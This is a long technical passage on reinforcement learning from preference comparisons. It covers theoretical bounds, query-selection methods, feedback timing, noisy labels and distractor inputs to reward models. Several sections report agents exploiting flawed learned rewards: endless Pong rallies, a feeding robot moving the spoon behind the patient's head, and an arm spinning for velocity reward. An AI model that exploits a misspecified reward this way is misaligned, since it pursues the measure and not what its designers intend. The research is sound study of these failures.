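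Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was sometimes poor when connectivity was high too. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the worst-case definition of connectivity, under which a low value means that some reward functions are hard to learn, though the true one may not be among them. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, which is the opposite of what they saw. Small margins better explain poor accuracy despite high connectivity. When connectivity is low but not zero, the bounds no longer guarantee success, but they don't prove that low connectivity causes failure, so the evidence that it is a warning sign comes from the experiments.

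Two further experiments support the role of margins. One replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced values in the same order, which widened the narrowest gaps. Accuracy rose substantially when data were scarce, mostly on the pairs whose rewards had been closest, and the advantage shrank as the dataset grew.

In the other, they multiplied the true reward by different factors and chose the losers to maximise connectivity. Choosing losers this way raised connectivity for every factor but improved accuracy only when the factor was large. With a small factor, the margins were too narrow for better-chosen comparisons to help.

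### Four preference datasets

The same measurements are possible on real data. Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of preferences between written responses. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following, using labels from a stronger reward model:

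| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and have much lower connectivity to the test comparisons. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and the highest accuracy. These results fit the theory, except that PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and slightly smaller margins. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin size, and the margins come from the learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown.

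The absolute values of connectivity are hard to interpret. For these datasets, the paper uses a version of the measure that equals 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's own training set scores 0.0009. This is probably because the measure depends on the direction in which thousands of features vary least, which a finite sample estimates badly. It seems safer to use the values to rank datasets than to interpret their size.

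### Covering one good policy

These tests fix the test distribution Q in advance, but an agent trained on the learned reward creates its own distribution, which depends on the reward's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its predictive quality on the training data and on the optimised policy's behaviour. For language models, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound in which part of the error depends on the reward model's training error and on how well the preference data cover the policy's responses. More labels reduce the training error, and labels on responses closer to the policy's improve the coverage. The bound doesn't show how to divide a labelling budget between the two.

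Offline reinforcement learning allows a weaker requirement. The recordings need to cover one good policy, not everything an agent might try. A standard coverage coefficient, used by Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, is the largest value of

C = (how often the good policy takes action a in state s) / (how often the recordings do)

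over all states, actions and time steps. If the good policy makes a certain move 10% of the time and the recordings contain it 1% of the time, C is at least 10. If the recordings never contain it, C is infinite. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can then guarantee a better result than the policy that made the recordings.

When the data contain only an expert's trajectories, C = 1 for the expert's policy, which is the best possible value. But these guarantees apply to pessimistic algorithms, which avoid whatever the data leave uncertain. An ordinary relearner maximises whatever the reward model outputs, so the data would have to cover every policy it might reach. So C = 1 is consistent with the evidence that reward models need examples of failure.

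Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines a coefficient that accounts for this. For each candidate reward, it divides the error in the average reward difference between the good policy and a baseline policy by the typical error on the compared pairs, then takes the largest ratio. In the four-behaviour example with two separate groups, suppose the good policy always does D. If the baseline always does A, the coefficient is infinite, because a candidate can fit all the data and still be wrong by any amount about the difference between D and A. If the baseline always does C, the coefficient is finite. The labels show that D is better than C, but they still don't show that running is better than flailing.

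### How many comparisons good coverage saves

Covering every step of a good policy is much easier than covering its whole trajectories. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and the recordings contain the right action half the time at each step. The coefficient per step is 2. But only about one recorded trajectory in a million (2²⁰) gets every step right, so the coefficient for whole trajectories is about a million.

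*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concluded that the larger coefficient is unavoidable without further assumptions when people compare whole trajectories, even if the reward depends only on states and actions. Ren and Xie nevertheless prove a bound that uses the smaller one. For n comparisons of trajectories with H steps, their pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best policy's return by roughly

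H²√(C/n)

multiplied by constants that depend on the preference formula. The largest possible return is H, so the shortfall as a fraction of it grows as H√(C/n). Keeping that fraction fixed takes four times as many comparisons if episodes are twice as long, and ten times as many if C is ten times as large.

The proof relies on the return being a sum of rewards, which lets the learner work out the value of each action from trajectories that are partly right. If the learned reward's typical error in the return of a recorded trajectory is e, its average error in the good policy's return is at most √(HC) × e. In the 20-step example, the factor √(HC) is √40, or about 6. The same argument with the coefficient for whole trajectories would give a factor of about 1,000.

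I'm not sure how this bound fits with the earlier negative result. Part of the difficulty may be in the constants, because Ren and Xie treat the preference formula as fixed. A constant of this kind can become very large when returns differ widely, as c does in the connectivity bound.

Their other assumptions are also strong. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the class of value functions must be able to represent, at least approximately, the results of the algorithm's updates. Both trajectories in every pair must come independently from one fixed policy, which isn't the case when the sampler improves between rounds.

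Good coverage is not enough if the outcome isn't a sum over steps. Ren and Xie study tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, with each recording labelled for the whole outcome. They prove that even with C at most 2 and a deterministic environment, any algorithm may need twice as many recordings for each extra step. For 20 steps, their bound requires about 260,000 recordings to bring the expected gap in success probability below one eighth.

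*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that starts with N unlabelled trajectories and asks for K comparisons. The bound on its shortfall from the best policy has one term that shrinks as √(C/N) and another that shrinks as 1/√K. C measures how much larger the errors in estimated values can be on the best policy's behaviour than on the N trajectories. More comparisons shrink only the second term, so they can't compensate for trajectories that omit good behaviour. The theorem assumes that C is finite, that the function classes are rich enough, and that a limited number of comparisons can determine the differences between returns.

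In the main theorem, the algorithm can collect new trajectories for the labeller to compare, but the practical version selects pairs from the existing recordings. For that case, Yang and colleagues give a bound with an extra term, which grows with how much more often a state is visited under the best policy than in the recordings.

With only ten comparisons of 50-step segments per task, their method averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, against 57.0 for the best alternative. Some of this success depended little on the learned reward. In a pushing task, offline training with every reward set to zero scored 57.5, their method scored 59.1, and three of the four other preference-based methods scored below 17. The learned reward mattered much more in a sweeping task, where their method scored 78.5 and training with zero reward scored 29.0.

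### Bounds and deep networks

These bounds are too loose to give usable error estimates for deep networks, or even for the linear reward models trained on real preferences. For UltraFeedback, if no true or learned reward gap exceeds the average margin of 11.3, the squared error can't be larger than about 500. But at the dataset's connectivity of 0.0009, with 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the connectivity bound allows an average squared error of about 19 million, even without the complexity term.

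A network can represent more reward functions than a linear model. This can lower connectivity but never raise it, because connectivity is a minimum over all pairs of functions in the class. If a network can fit the data while giving unseen behaviour any reward, the data don't determine that reward, as with the table with two separate groups. In practice, training tends to produce some of the rewards that fit the data rather than others, and networks often extrapolate sensibly. The bounds don't account for this tendency, so they can't show when it will lead to the right reward.

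Estimating connectivity for a network is also difficult. Pukdee and colleagues estimated it by training two small networks to agree on the compared pairs and disagree elsewhere. If training misses the worst pair of functions, the estimate is too high. They suggest using a linear model as a stand-in. If a network can represent every linear reward, its connectivity can't be higher than the linear model's. The linear value can therefore show that the network's connectivity is low, but not that it is high.

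## Choosing the pairs, timing the feedback and handling wrong answers

A labeller can compare only a tiny share of the possible pairs, so the choice of pairs can produce very different datasets from the same pool of trajectories. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the labeller the 10% that seemed most informative. Most later methods also score candidates and keep the best, but they calculate the score differently.

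### Four ways to choose pairs

For B-Pref, their 2021 benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared four basic methods:

- Uniform selection draws pairs at random from the stored segments.
- Disagreement-based selection requires an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately. Each model predicts the probability that the labeller will prefer one segment to the other, and the program keeps the pairs for which these predictions vary most.
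- Entropy-based selection can use a single reward model. The program keeps the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half.
- Coverage-based selection doesn't use the reward model. The program writes all the states in a pair of segments as one long list of numbers and measures the Euclidean distance between lists. It then chooses pairs one at a time so that every candidate is close to some chosen pair.

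They also tried hybrids, which shortlist uncertain pairs and then spread the final choice across the shortlist.

A further score, expected information gain, is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is high when each model is confident but the models contradict each other. Here are the scores for four pairs, given the predictions of three models:

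| Predicted probabilities | Entropy of the average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.48 |
| 0.64, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.027 | 0.18 |

The top three pairs have the same entropy, although every model gives the first one even odds. If its two segments really are equally good and the labeller answers at random, entropy-based selection will keep choosing pairs like it. Selecting by variance avoids that problem, but it gives the second and fourth pairs the same score. A label for the fourth is more than twice as informative, because an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against the two models that predicted 99%.

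### B-Pref and the 2017 result

Lee and colleagues tested the selection methods on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker, with ten runs per method. Selecting pairs by disagreement or entropy led to the best agents. Coverage-based selection did no better than uniform selection and took longer to compute.

The uncertain pairs included more ties, which still train the reward model because the loss pulls the two totals together.

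The poor result for coverage is consistent with the theory in the previous section. Connectivity depends on whether the comparisons constrain differences in reward, but the distance used in B-Pref treats all the numbers in the state alike, even those that don't affect the reward. Pairs can therefore be far apart by this measure without connecting good behaviour to bad.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement-based selection was worse than random selection on some tasks. The simplest explanation for the difference from B-Pref's result is that the effect depends on the task. B-Pref's comparison covers one task, while the 2017 experiments covered a range of robotics tasks and Atari games.

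The pool of candidates may also matter. The agents in B-Pref explored before labelling started, and the program chose pairs from all their stored experience. In the 2017 experiments, the first clips came from an untrained policy. If a pool contains little useful behaviour, the pairs that cause the most disagreement may just be strange.

Both studies estimated disagreement from only three reward models, so their estimates were very noisy. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance calculated from three of them is as large as the variance itself. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation and suggested instead choosing queries by the expected value of the information each would provide.

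### Active selection since B-Pref

Shin and colleagues compared selection methods on fixed recordings. They estimated uncertainty either with an ensemble or with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to obtain varied predictions. The table shows the five datasets on which a good policy required a good reward. A score of 100 matches offline training with the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy:

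| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium-sized maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five, while dropout usually did worse than random. These are averages over only three runs, and the kitchen scores exaggerate small differences because the true-reward policy scored just 0.3 before rescaling. Still, the dropout result suggests that selecting pairs with a bad estimate of uncertainty can be worse than selecting them at random.

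Zhou and Biyik found in 2026 that the score used to select pairs also matters. They selected each task's comparisons from a pool of 150,000 pairs and tested five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only score that did at least as well as random selection with all five. With pairs selected by disagreement or entropy, the two best estimation methods predicted held-out preferences no better than with random pairs. The benefit of information gain was clear for ensembles (p < 0.001) but not for Zhou and Biyik's own method (p = 0.077), which already learned well from random pairs. Better predictions made little difference to the policies trained on the learned rewards.

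Another weakness of scoring pairs one at a time is that the ten highest-scoring pairs may all provide nearly the same information. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead select a batch of pairs by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing measurements that are informative together. They prove guarantees for performance during learning and for the final policy. Batches also let several people label at once.

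Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that a robot may barely move in an uncertain clip, which makes the clip hard for people to judge and not very useful. Their method keeps pairs in which the robot's hand moves over a wide area, then prefers those in which it moves in different directions. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, adding their techniques to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. *CLARIFY* (2025) considers both ease of judging and uncertainty. It first favours pairs that a learned distance measure rates as easy to tell apart, then chooses those with the most disagreement.

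The labeller in *SENIOR*'s simulations was a program that never made mistakes, so the gain doesn't show that easier questions produce better answers. Ni and colleagues also added a reward for exploring states similar to the ones the labeller preferred, which accounts for some of the improvement.

*UBP2* (2026) adds the predicted preference to the uncertainty, so the labeller sees more behaviour that is probably good. This suits its goal of improving the current agent's plans, but it could be risky for a reward that new agents will reuse, since the longest HalfCheetah runs produced datasets with too little bad behaviour.

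Clever selection of pairs can also matter much less than other design choices. In *LEMUR* (2026), entropy-based selection from a tenfold pool of candidates was only modestly better than uniform selection, and the amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered much more.

### Clips or single frames

Christiano and colleagues also found that it mattered how much behaviour each comparison showed. On the simulated robotics tasks, they replaced clips of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps, with single frames. Performance differed greatly, and they estimated that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match the original results. They didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.

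Identifiability may explain part of the difference. Because the labels came from an oracle, comparisons of single steps reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, the oracle would give the same single-step answers whether three kinds of step had rewards of 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 9 and 10. Comparing two-step clips can distinguish these cases. Two middle steps total 4 in the first case and 18 in the second, while one low and one high step total 11 in both, so the oracle prefers the low-high clip in the first case and the middle-step clip in the second.

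Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

They also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, to test whether comparisons lose information that a numerical score would provide. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

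### Feedback at the start or throughout training

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using 700 synthetic labels on the robotics tasks and about 5,000 on Atari. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player often misses the ball but rarely wins a point, so the early clips contained many lost points and few won.

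Feedback during training can correct such errors because the policy tends to learn behaviour that the reward model overrates, and the labeller then sees that behaviour in the clips. Suppose the model gives HalfCheetah too much reward both for rolling on its back and for sliding on its chest, and the policy discovers rolling first. Rolling soon fills the clips, the labeller rejects it, and the predicted reward for rolling falls. The policy then returns to running. If it never tries sliding, no clip shows that behaviour and the model continues to overrate it. The original policy performs well, but a new one trained on the same reward model may discover sliding and keep doing it. Something similar may have happened in the Atari games where Ibarz and colleagues' frozen rewards failed.

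Some implementations also discard old feedback. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the model no longer trained on the first 2,500, which included the 500 comparisons of the untrained policy. Its scores for clumsy behaviour could then drift, which would matter when training a new agent, because a new agent starts out clumsy.

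Keeping the old data doesn't always solve the problem. Tien and colleagues started with a reward model trained on their recordings and ran 50 rounds of feedback. In each round they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the recordings, and added the results to the dataset. The policy still performed badly, although the reward model continued to predict preferences very accurately. They call the experiment preliminary, but it shows that feedback on the current policy can fail even to produce a good sampler.

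The rate of feedback seems less important than whether it continues. Christiano and colleagues gradually reduced the rate, and on the robotics tasks it halved after two million steps. Lee and colleagues compared a constant number of questions per session with increasing and decreasing numbers, keeping the total the same. In most environments the schedule made little difference to the sampler. The schedule might matter more for a relearner, because a decreasing one collects more labels while the sampler still performs poorly.

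### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Correcting errors as the policy makes them is a bad plan if the errors are dangerous. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) presents ReQueST, a method in which people give feedback on such behaviour before an agent tries it.

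ReQueST starts with a learned world model, which generates plausible starting states and predicts how each action changes the state. An optimiser then searches for imagined trajectories that would be useful to label. It looks for four kinds:

- trajectories with high predicted reward, which may reveal exploits
- trajectories with low predicted reward, which may reveal good behaviour that the model wrongly penalises
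- trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- trajectories unlike those already labelled

The user assigns rewards to the states in these trajectories instead of comparing pairs. The program retrains the ensemble on these rewards and repeats the search. The agent trains on the learned reward only after this process finishes.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game. The learned rewards transferred to new starting states significantly better than those from earlier methods. ReQueST also trained the reward model to detect unsafe states and corrected exploits before deployment. Its labels don't depend on which states one sampler happens to visit, which addresses the weakness of ordinary online feedback.

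The method needs a world model that is accurate for any behaviour worth asking users about, including dangerous behaviour. This requires suitable data, collected safely. If the recordings never show a robot near a ditch, for example, the model may not predict what happens there. The designer must also decide how realistic the imagined trajectories have to be. A strict requirement keeps them close to the recorded data, where exploits are less likely to appear, but a loose one produces situations that could never occur. Real users would also have to understand the generated scenes well enough to judge them, and experiments with simulated users can't test whether they do.

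### Wrong answers

Tien and colleagues studied the effect of imperfect labels by changing one aspect of the simulated user at a time. They compared these four users with an oracle:

| User | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives earlier rewards less weight, by a factor of 0.99 per step |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both trajectories fall below a threshold |
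| Mistakes | Flips 10% of its answers at random |

The reward models trained with the stochastic and skipping users had test accuracy at least as high as those trained with the oracle, but led to far worse policies.

The stochastic user mislabelled only 2.7% of the 7,140 comparisons in the medium-sized dataset (roughly 195) and 2.9% of the 52,326 in the largest (roughly 1,500). The largest dataset gave worse results than the medium-sized one even though the error rates were almost the same.

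This does not necessarily contradict the theory that Bradley-Terry noise reveals the size of reward differences, because the theory assumes that the learner knows every preference probability exactly. Here each pair had a single label, so the learner could not measure how often the user would make a mistake on that pair.

The skipping user never gives a wrong answer and only removes comparisons between two bad trajectories, so its poor results suggest that the reward model needs to learn which of two failures is worse. This agrees with McKinney and colleagues' explanation of the HalfCheetah failures. In B-Pref, however, a skipping labeller led to better agents than an oracle did on Quadruped. This could be because B-Pref's sampler continued to receive new labels, or because its labeller skipped a pair only when both segments scored below about 10% of the current policy's average.

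Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards in the Feeding task, averaged over three runs:

| Labels | Distance on preference data | Distance on the trained policy's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Stochastic | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the preference data but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies. Tien and colleagues conclude that it approximates the true reward on familiar data but generalises badly. Their estimate of the shift between the preference data and the policies' behaviour also rose, from 4.7 with the oracle to 13.2 with the stochastic user.

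The reversal appears in these averages but is small. All four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97 with the true reward. Differences this small don't explain a large drop in performance by themselves, but an average over many transitions can hide a serious error in the few that an agent learns to exploit.

Changing the loss can limit the damage from wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability P, the adjusted prediction is

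P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

Suppose the formula gives A a 99.9% chance of being preferred, but the labeller picks B by accident. The ordinary loss is 6.9, and it would grow without limit as the predicted chance for A approached 100%. The adjusted loss is 2.98 and cannot exceed 3.0, so one mistake on an easy pair has much less influence.

Lee and colleagues tried a similar remedy called label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It barely helped on a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, 10% of them wrong. But smoothing also shrinks large differences in reward, which the 2017 adjustment does not. It trains the model towards a 95% prediction even when the label is right, and that corresponds to a difference of only 2.9 between the two totals. The weak result for smoothing therefore doesn't show that adjusting the prediction would fail.

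## What the reward model is allowed to observe

A comparison shows which behaviour the labeller prefers but not why, so a reward model can fit every label and still reward the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. Colour is a distractor feature, an input with no influence on the true reward, but it predicts the labels as well as size does.

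Suppose that the reward model adds one weight for picking up a large box and another for picking up a red one. In training, the difference between the two clips is always the sum of the weights, so all three of these models have the same loss:

| Weight on size | Weight on colour | P(large preferred), large red against small blue | P(large preferred), large blue against small red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
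| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them together and produces the model in the middle row. The three models make identical predictions on held-out pairs with the usual colours, so testing on those pairs can't reveal the problem.

Even an imperfect correlation can give a distractor weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens in a log-linear model. Preferred behaviour may have more of the distractor on average, or the distractor may vary with a feature that matters and pick up some of that feature's weight. Both depend on where the data came from, so more comparisons from the same source don't remove the error. This need not contradict Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee, which requires a model that can reproduce the labellers' preference probabilities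 exactly.

Optimisation then breaks the correlation, because an agent can often change a distractor without changing what it was correlated with. Suppose the learned reward for reaching a target is the arm's closeness to it, from 0 to 1, plus 0.02 times the arm's speed. If recorded speeds range from 0 to 5, speed adds at most 0.1 and rarely affects a comparison. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gets a reward of 2 from speed alone, twice the maximum from closeness.

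### The feeding robot

In Feeding, the error came from an input that the true reward does depend on. The reward model received the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's as three signed numbers, and the true reward penalises the distance. Nearly all the recordings Tien and colleagues used show the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. Along the front-to-back axis, the signed difference and the correct score look like this:

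| Spoon position | Signed difference (cm) | Minus the distance (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | 10 | −10 |
| 30 cm behind | 30 | −30 |

The two columns agree in the first three rows, which cover almost all the data. The learned reward followed the signed difference. It correctly scored spilling the food below feeding the patient, but scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head above both.

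A neural network can easily represent a distance, but fitting the data hardly required this one to learn where the slope should reverse. The Itch Scratching reward had the same fault along another axis. It also favoured certain movements of the last two arm joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

### Removing distractors

The reward model has many more opportunities for this kind of mistake in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and the size of the torques. Eight of the reward model's 13 inputs are distractors: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the joints' angular velocities and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these step by step, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and removing all eight improved it drastically.

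Accuracy on held-out preferences also rose slightly, so the data contained some evidence against the distractors, but it was too weak to stop the model from using them.

In Feeding, 21 of the 40 inputs are distractors, including the robot's joint angles and the position of the patient's head. Removing them didn't help because the signed difference is a causal input and had to stay. Giving the reward model the distance itself would avoid this problem, but only a designer who had foreseen it would think to do that.

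Removing the distractors seemed to make Feeding less sensitive to noisy labels. Noisy labels nearly tripled the estimated distribution shift when the distractors were present, but raised it only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

### Hiding a feature that matters

Removing the wrong input can be much worse than leaving a distractor in. Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food in Feeding and compared three policies:

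| Reward used for training | Food information | True return | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | Available | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned | Hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True | Hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row shows that a policy doesn't need to observe the food to feed the patient. The true reward still falls when food spills, so the policy can learn by trial and error to keep the spoon steady. The reward model's task is harder because it has to fit the labels. If a labeller rejects a clip because the food fell, and the model can't observe the food, it can only fit that label using other features of the clip.

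In this feeding task, the reward model put extra weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, one joint angle and two components of the action. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A designer therefore can't choose the reward model's inputs based on what the policy needs to know.

This failure was easy to detect because the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on the preference data was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the model could observe the food. With noisy labels, the difference in this distance had been in the wrong direction. The 97.3% success rate is higher than the 60.3% in the main Feeding experiment, so the figures from this experiment are best compared only with each other.

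### Supplying a ready-made feature

In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the arm close to the itch, the contact point has moved by more than a minimum distance since the previous contact, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model received all the information needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position and force.

It still failed to learn them. Tien and colleagues tried adding data, enlarging the network, using perfect labels and removing the distractors, but none of these produced a policy that scratched successfully. They then added one input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just performed a proper scratch. Performance rose sharply, and the estimated distribution shift fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

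They suspect that the model learns simple correlations that involve only a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory, and so never learns a rule in which each variable matters only in context. That seems plausible, but the experiment is a rather generous test, because someone who can program the "scratched" indicator has already written the hardest part of the reward by hand.

An extra input may also not help. Ibarz and colleagues tried giving their Atari reward model the agent's action as well as the usual four stacked frames. This didn't improve performance, so they left actions out. Points in these games mostly depend on events visible on the screen, so the action probably added little. In Reacher, however, the true reward penalises large torques, which are the agent's actions, so a reward model without the action would lack an input that the true reward depends on.

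### Finding the errors with saliency maps

Tien and colleagues diagnosed these rewards with gradient saliency maps. They ran one of the policy's trajectories through the trained reward model and calculated how much the output would change at each time step if a given input changed slightly. They compared this with a second map of how widely each input varied during the trajectory, since even a small gradient matters if the input can become very large.

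For Reacher, the maps showed three errors. The learned reward rose as the signed difference between fingertip and target increased along one axis. It penalised torque at one joint and rewarded it at the other. It also rose slightly with the joints' angular velocities, because the recordings contained a few more states with both high speed and high reward than expected by chance. This gradient was small, but the arm spun so fast that the velocity term added more reward than reaching the target did. In Feeding, the gradient for the signed difference was nearly constant, when it should have changed sign at the mouth.

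The technique came from Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained reward models on transitions from an expert policy to predict the true reward directly, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In one gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 if the agent covered a block that had been visible in the previous image, and 0 otherwise.

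The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the new image. Michaud and colleagues guessed from this that the model had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agree on the training data because the agent covers the block when it reaches the goal.

They tested the guess with hand-made images. With the goal block deleted, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a second goal block on the grid, the output was about 0 when the agent reached the first. With many goal blocks, it was negative.

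The wrong rule still trained a good policy, even in a new gridworld with goals in both corners. There the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so a goal remained the best place to be. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would go straight to it.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model focused mostly on the score display. It only had to detect that the digits had changed, not read them. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to be useful, and the model focused on the ball instead. Ibarz and colleagues had already covered the score with a black background in 2018 to keep the reward model from using it.

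With the score removed, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, but it could still train an agent:

| Seaquest | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score removed | 934 | 540 |

A saliency map can show which inputs a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will harm a policy. Multiplying every reward by ten greatly changes the output but does not change the best policy, while a tiny change that reverses the ranking of the best two states can ruin it. Someone also has to recognise that a dependence is wrong, which was easy for a score display but would be harder for one of 40 robot measurements.

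### Could more varied data replace the other remedies?

If a correlation in the data causes the problem, the obvious fix is to collect trajectories that break the correlation. A few clips of the spoon behind the patient's head would provide the evidence needed to correct the Feeding model's error. Any other fix needs some advantage over collecting such clips.

Removing inputs requires no extra labels and works even for behaviour nobody has recorded, but someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Pechenizkiy and colleagues, 2024) automated this choice by rearranging a limited number of the network's connections during training to concentrate them on the relevant inputs. With a simulated labeller, this significantly outperformed several other methods on robotics tasks. It should work well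 for inputs unrelated to the labels. In the red-box example, though, nothing in the data favours dropping colour over dropping size, so varied data would still be necessary.

People can supply the missing information by saying which feature mattered. Hwang and colleagues attached a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits each trajectory's representation into a part that points along this vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference. The stricter of their two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards, so that features the reason doesn't mention, such as colour, can't influence the choice.

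They tested this on four simulated tasks with a large and a small cube. The large cube was always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Push and Place. The reward models learned from camera images, with 500 comparisons per task, and the table shows their accuracy after the colours were swapped:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
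| All four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four tasks, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

With the original colours, every model in the table was at least 83% accurate. The Pull model's accuracy of 5.3% after the swap means that its predictions followed colour almost perfectly.

The second row supports the case for varied data. Training on tasks with opposite colours raised accuracy on all four even without reasons, because no single colour was right everywhere. Adding reasons raised accuracy much further.

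More data of the same kind helped much less. In a version with two tasks and a compact list of measurements instead of images, Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per task. These are the results for Pick with swapped colours:

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |

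Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons included them, giving 78.3% accuracy on Pick. But with measurements as inputs and four tasks, they lowered accuracy on Pull from 90.7% to 86.0%. A program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. People may give reasons that are incomplete, or that sound good but had little to do with their choice.

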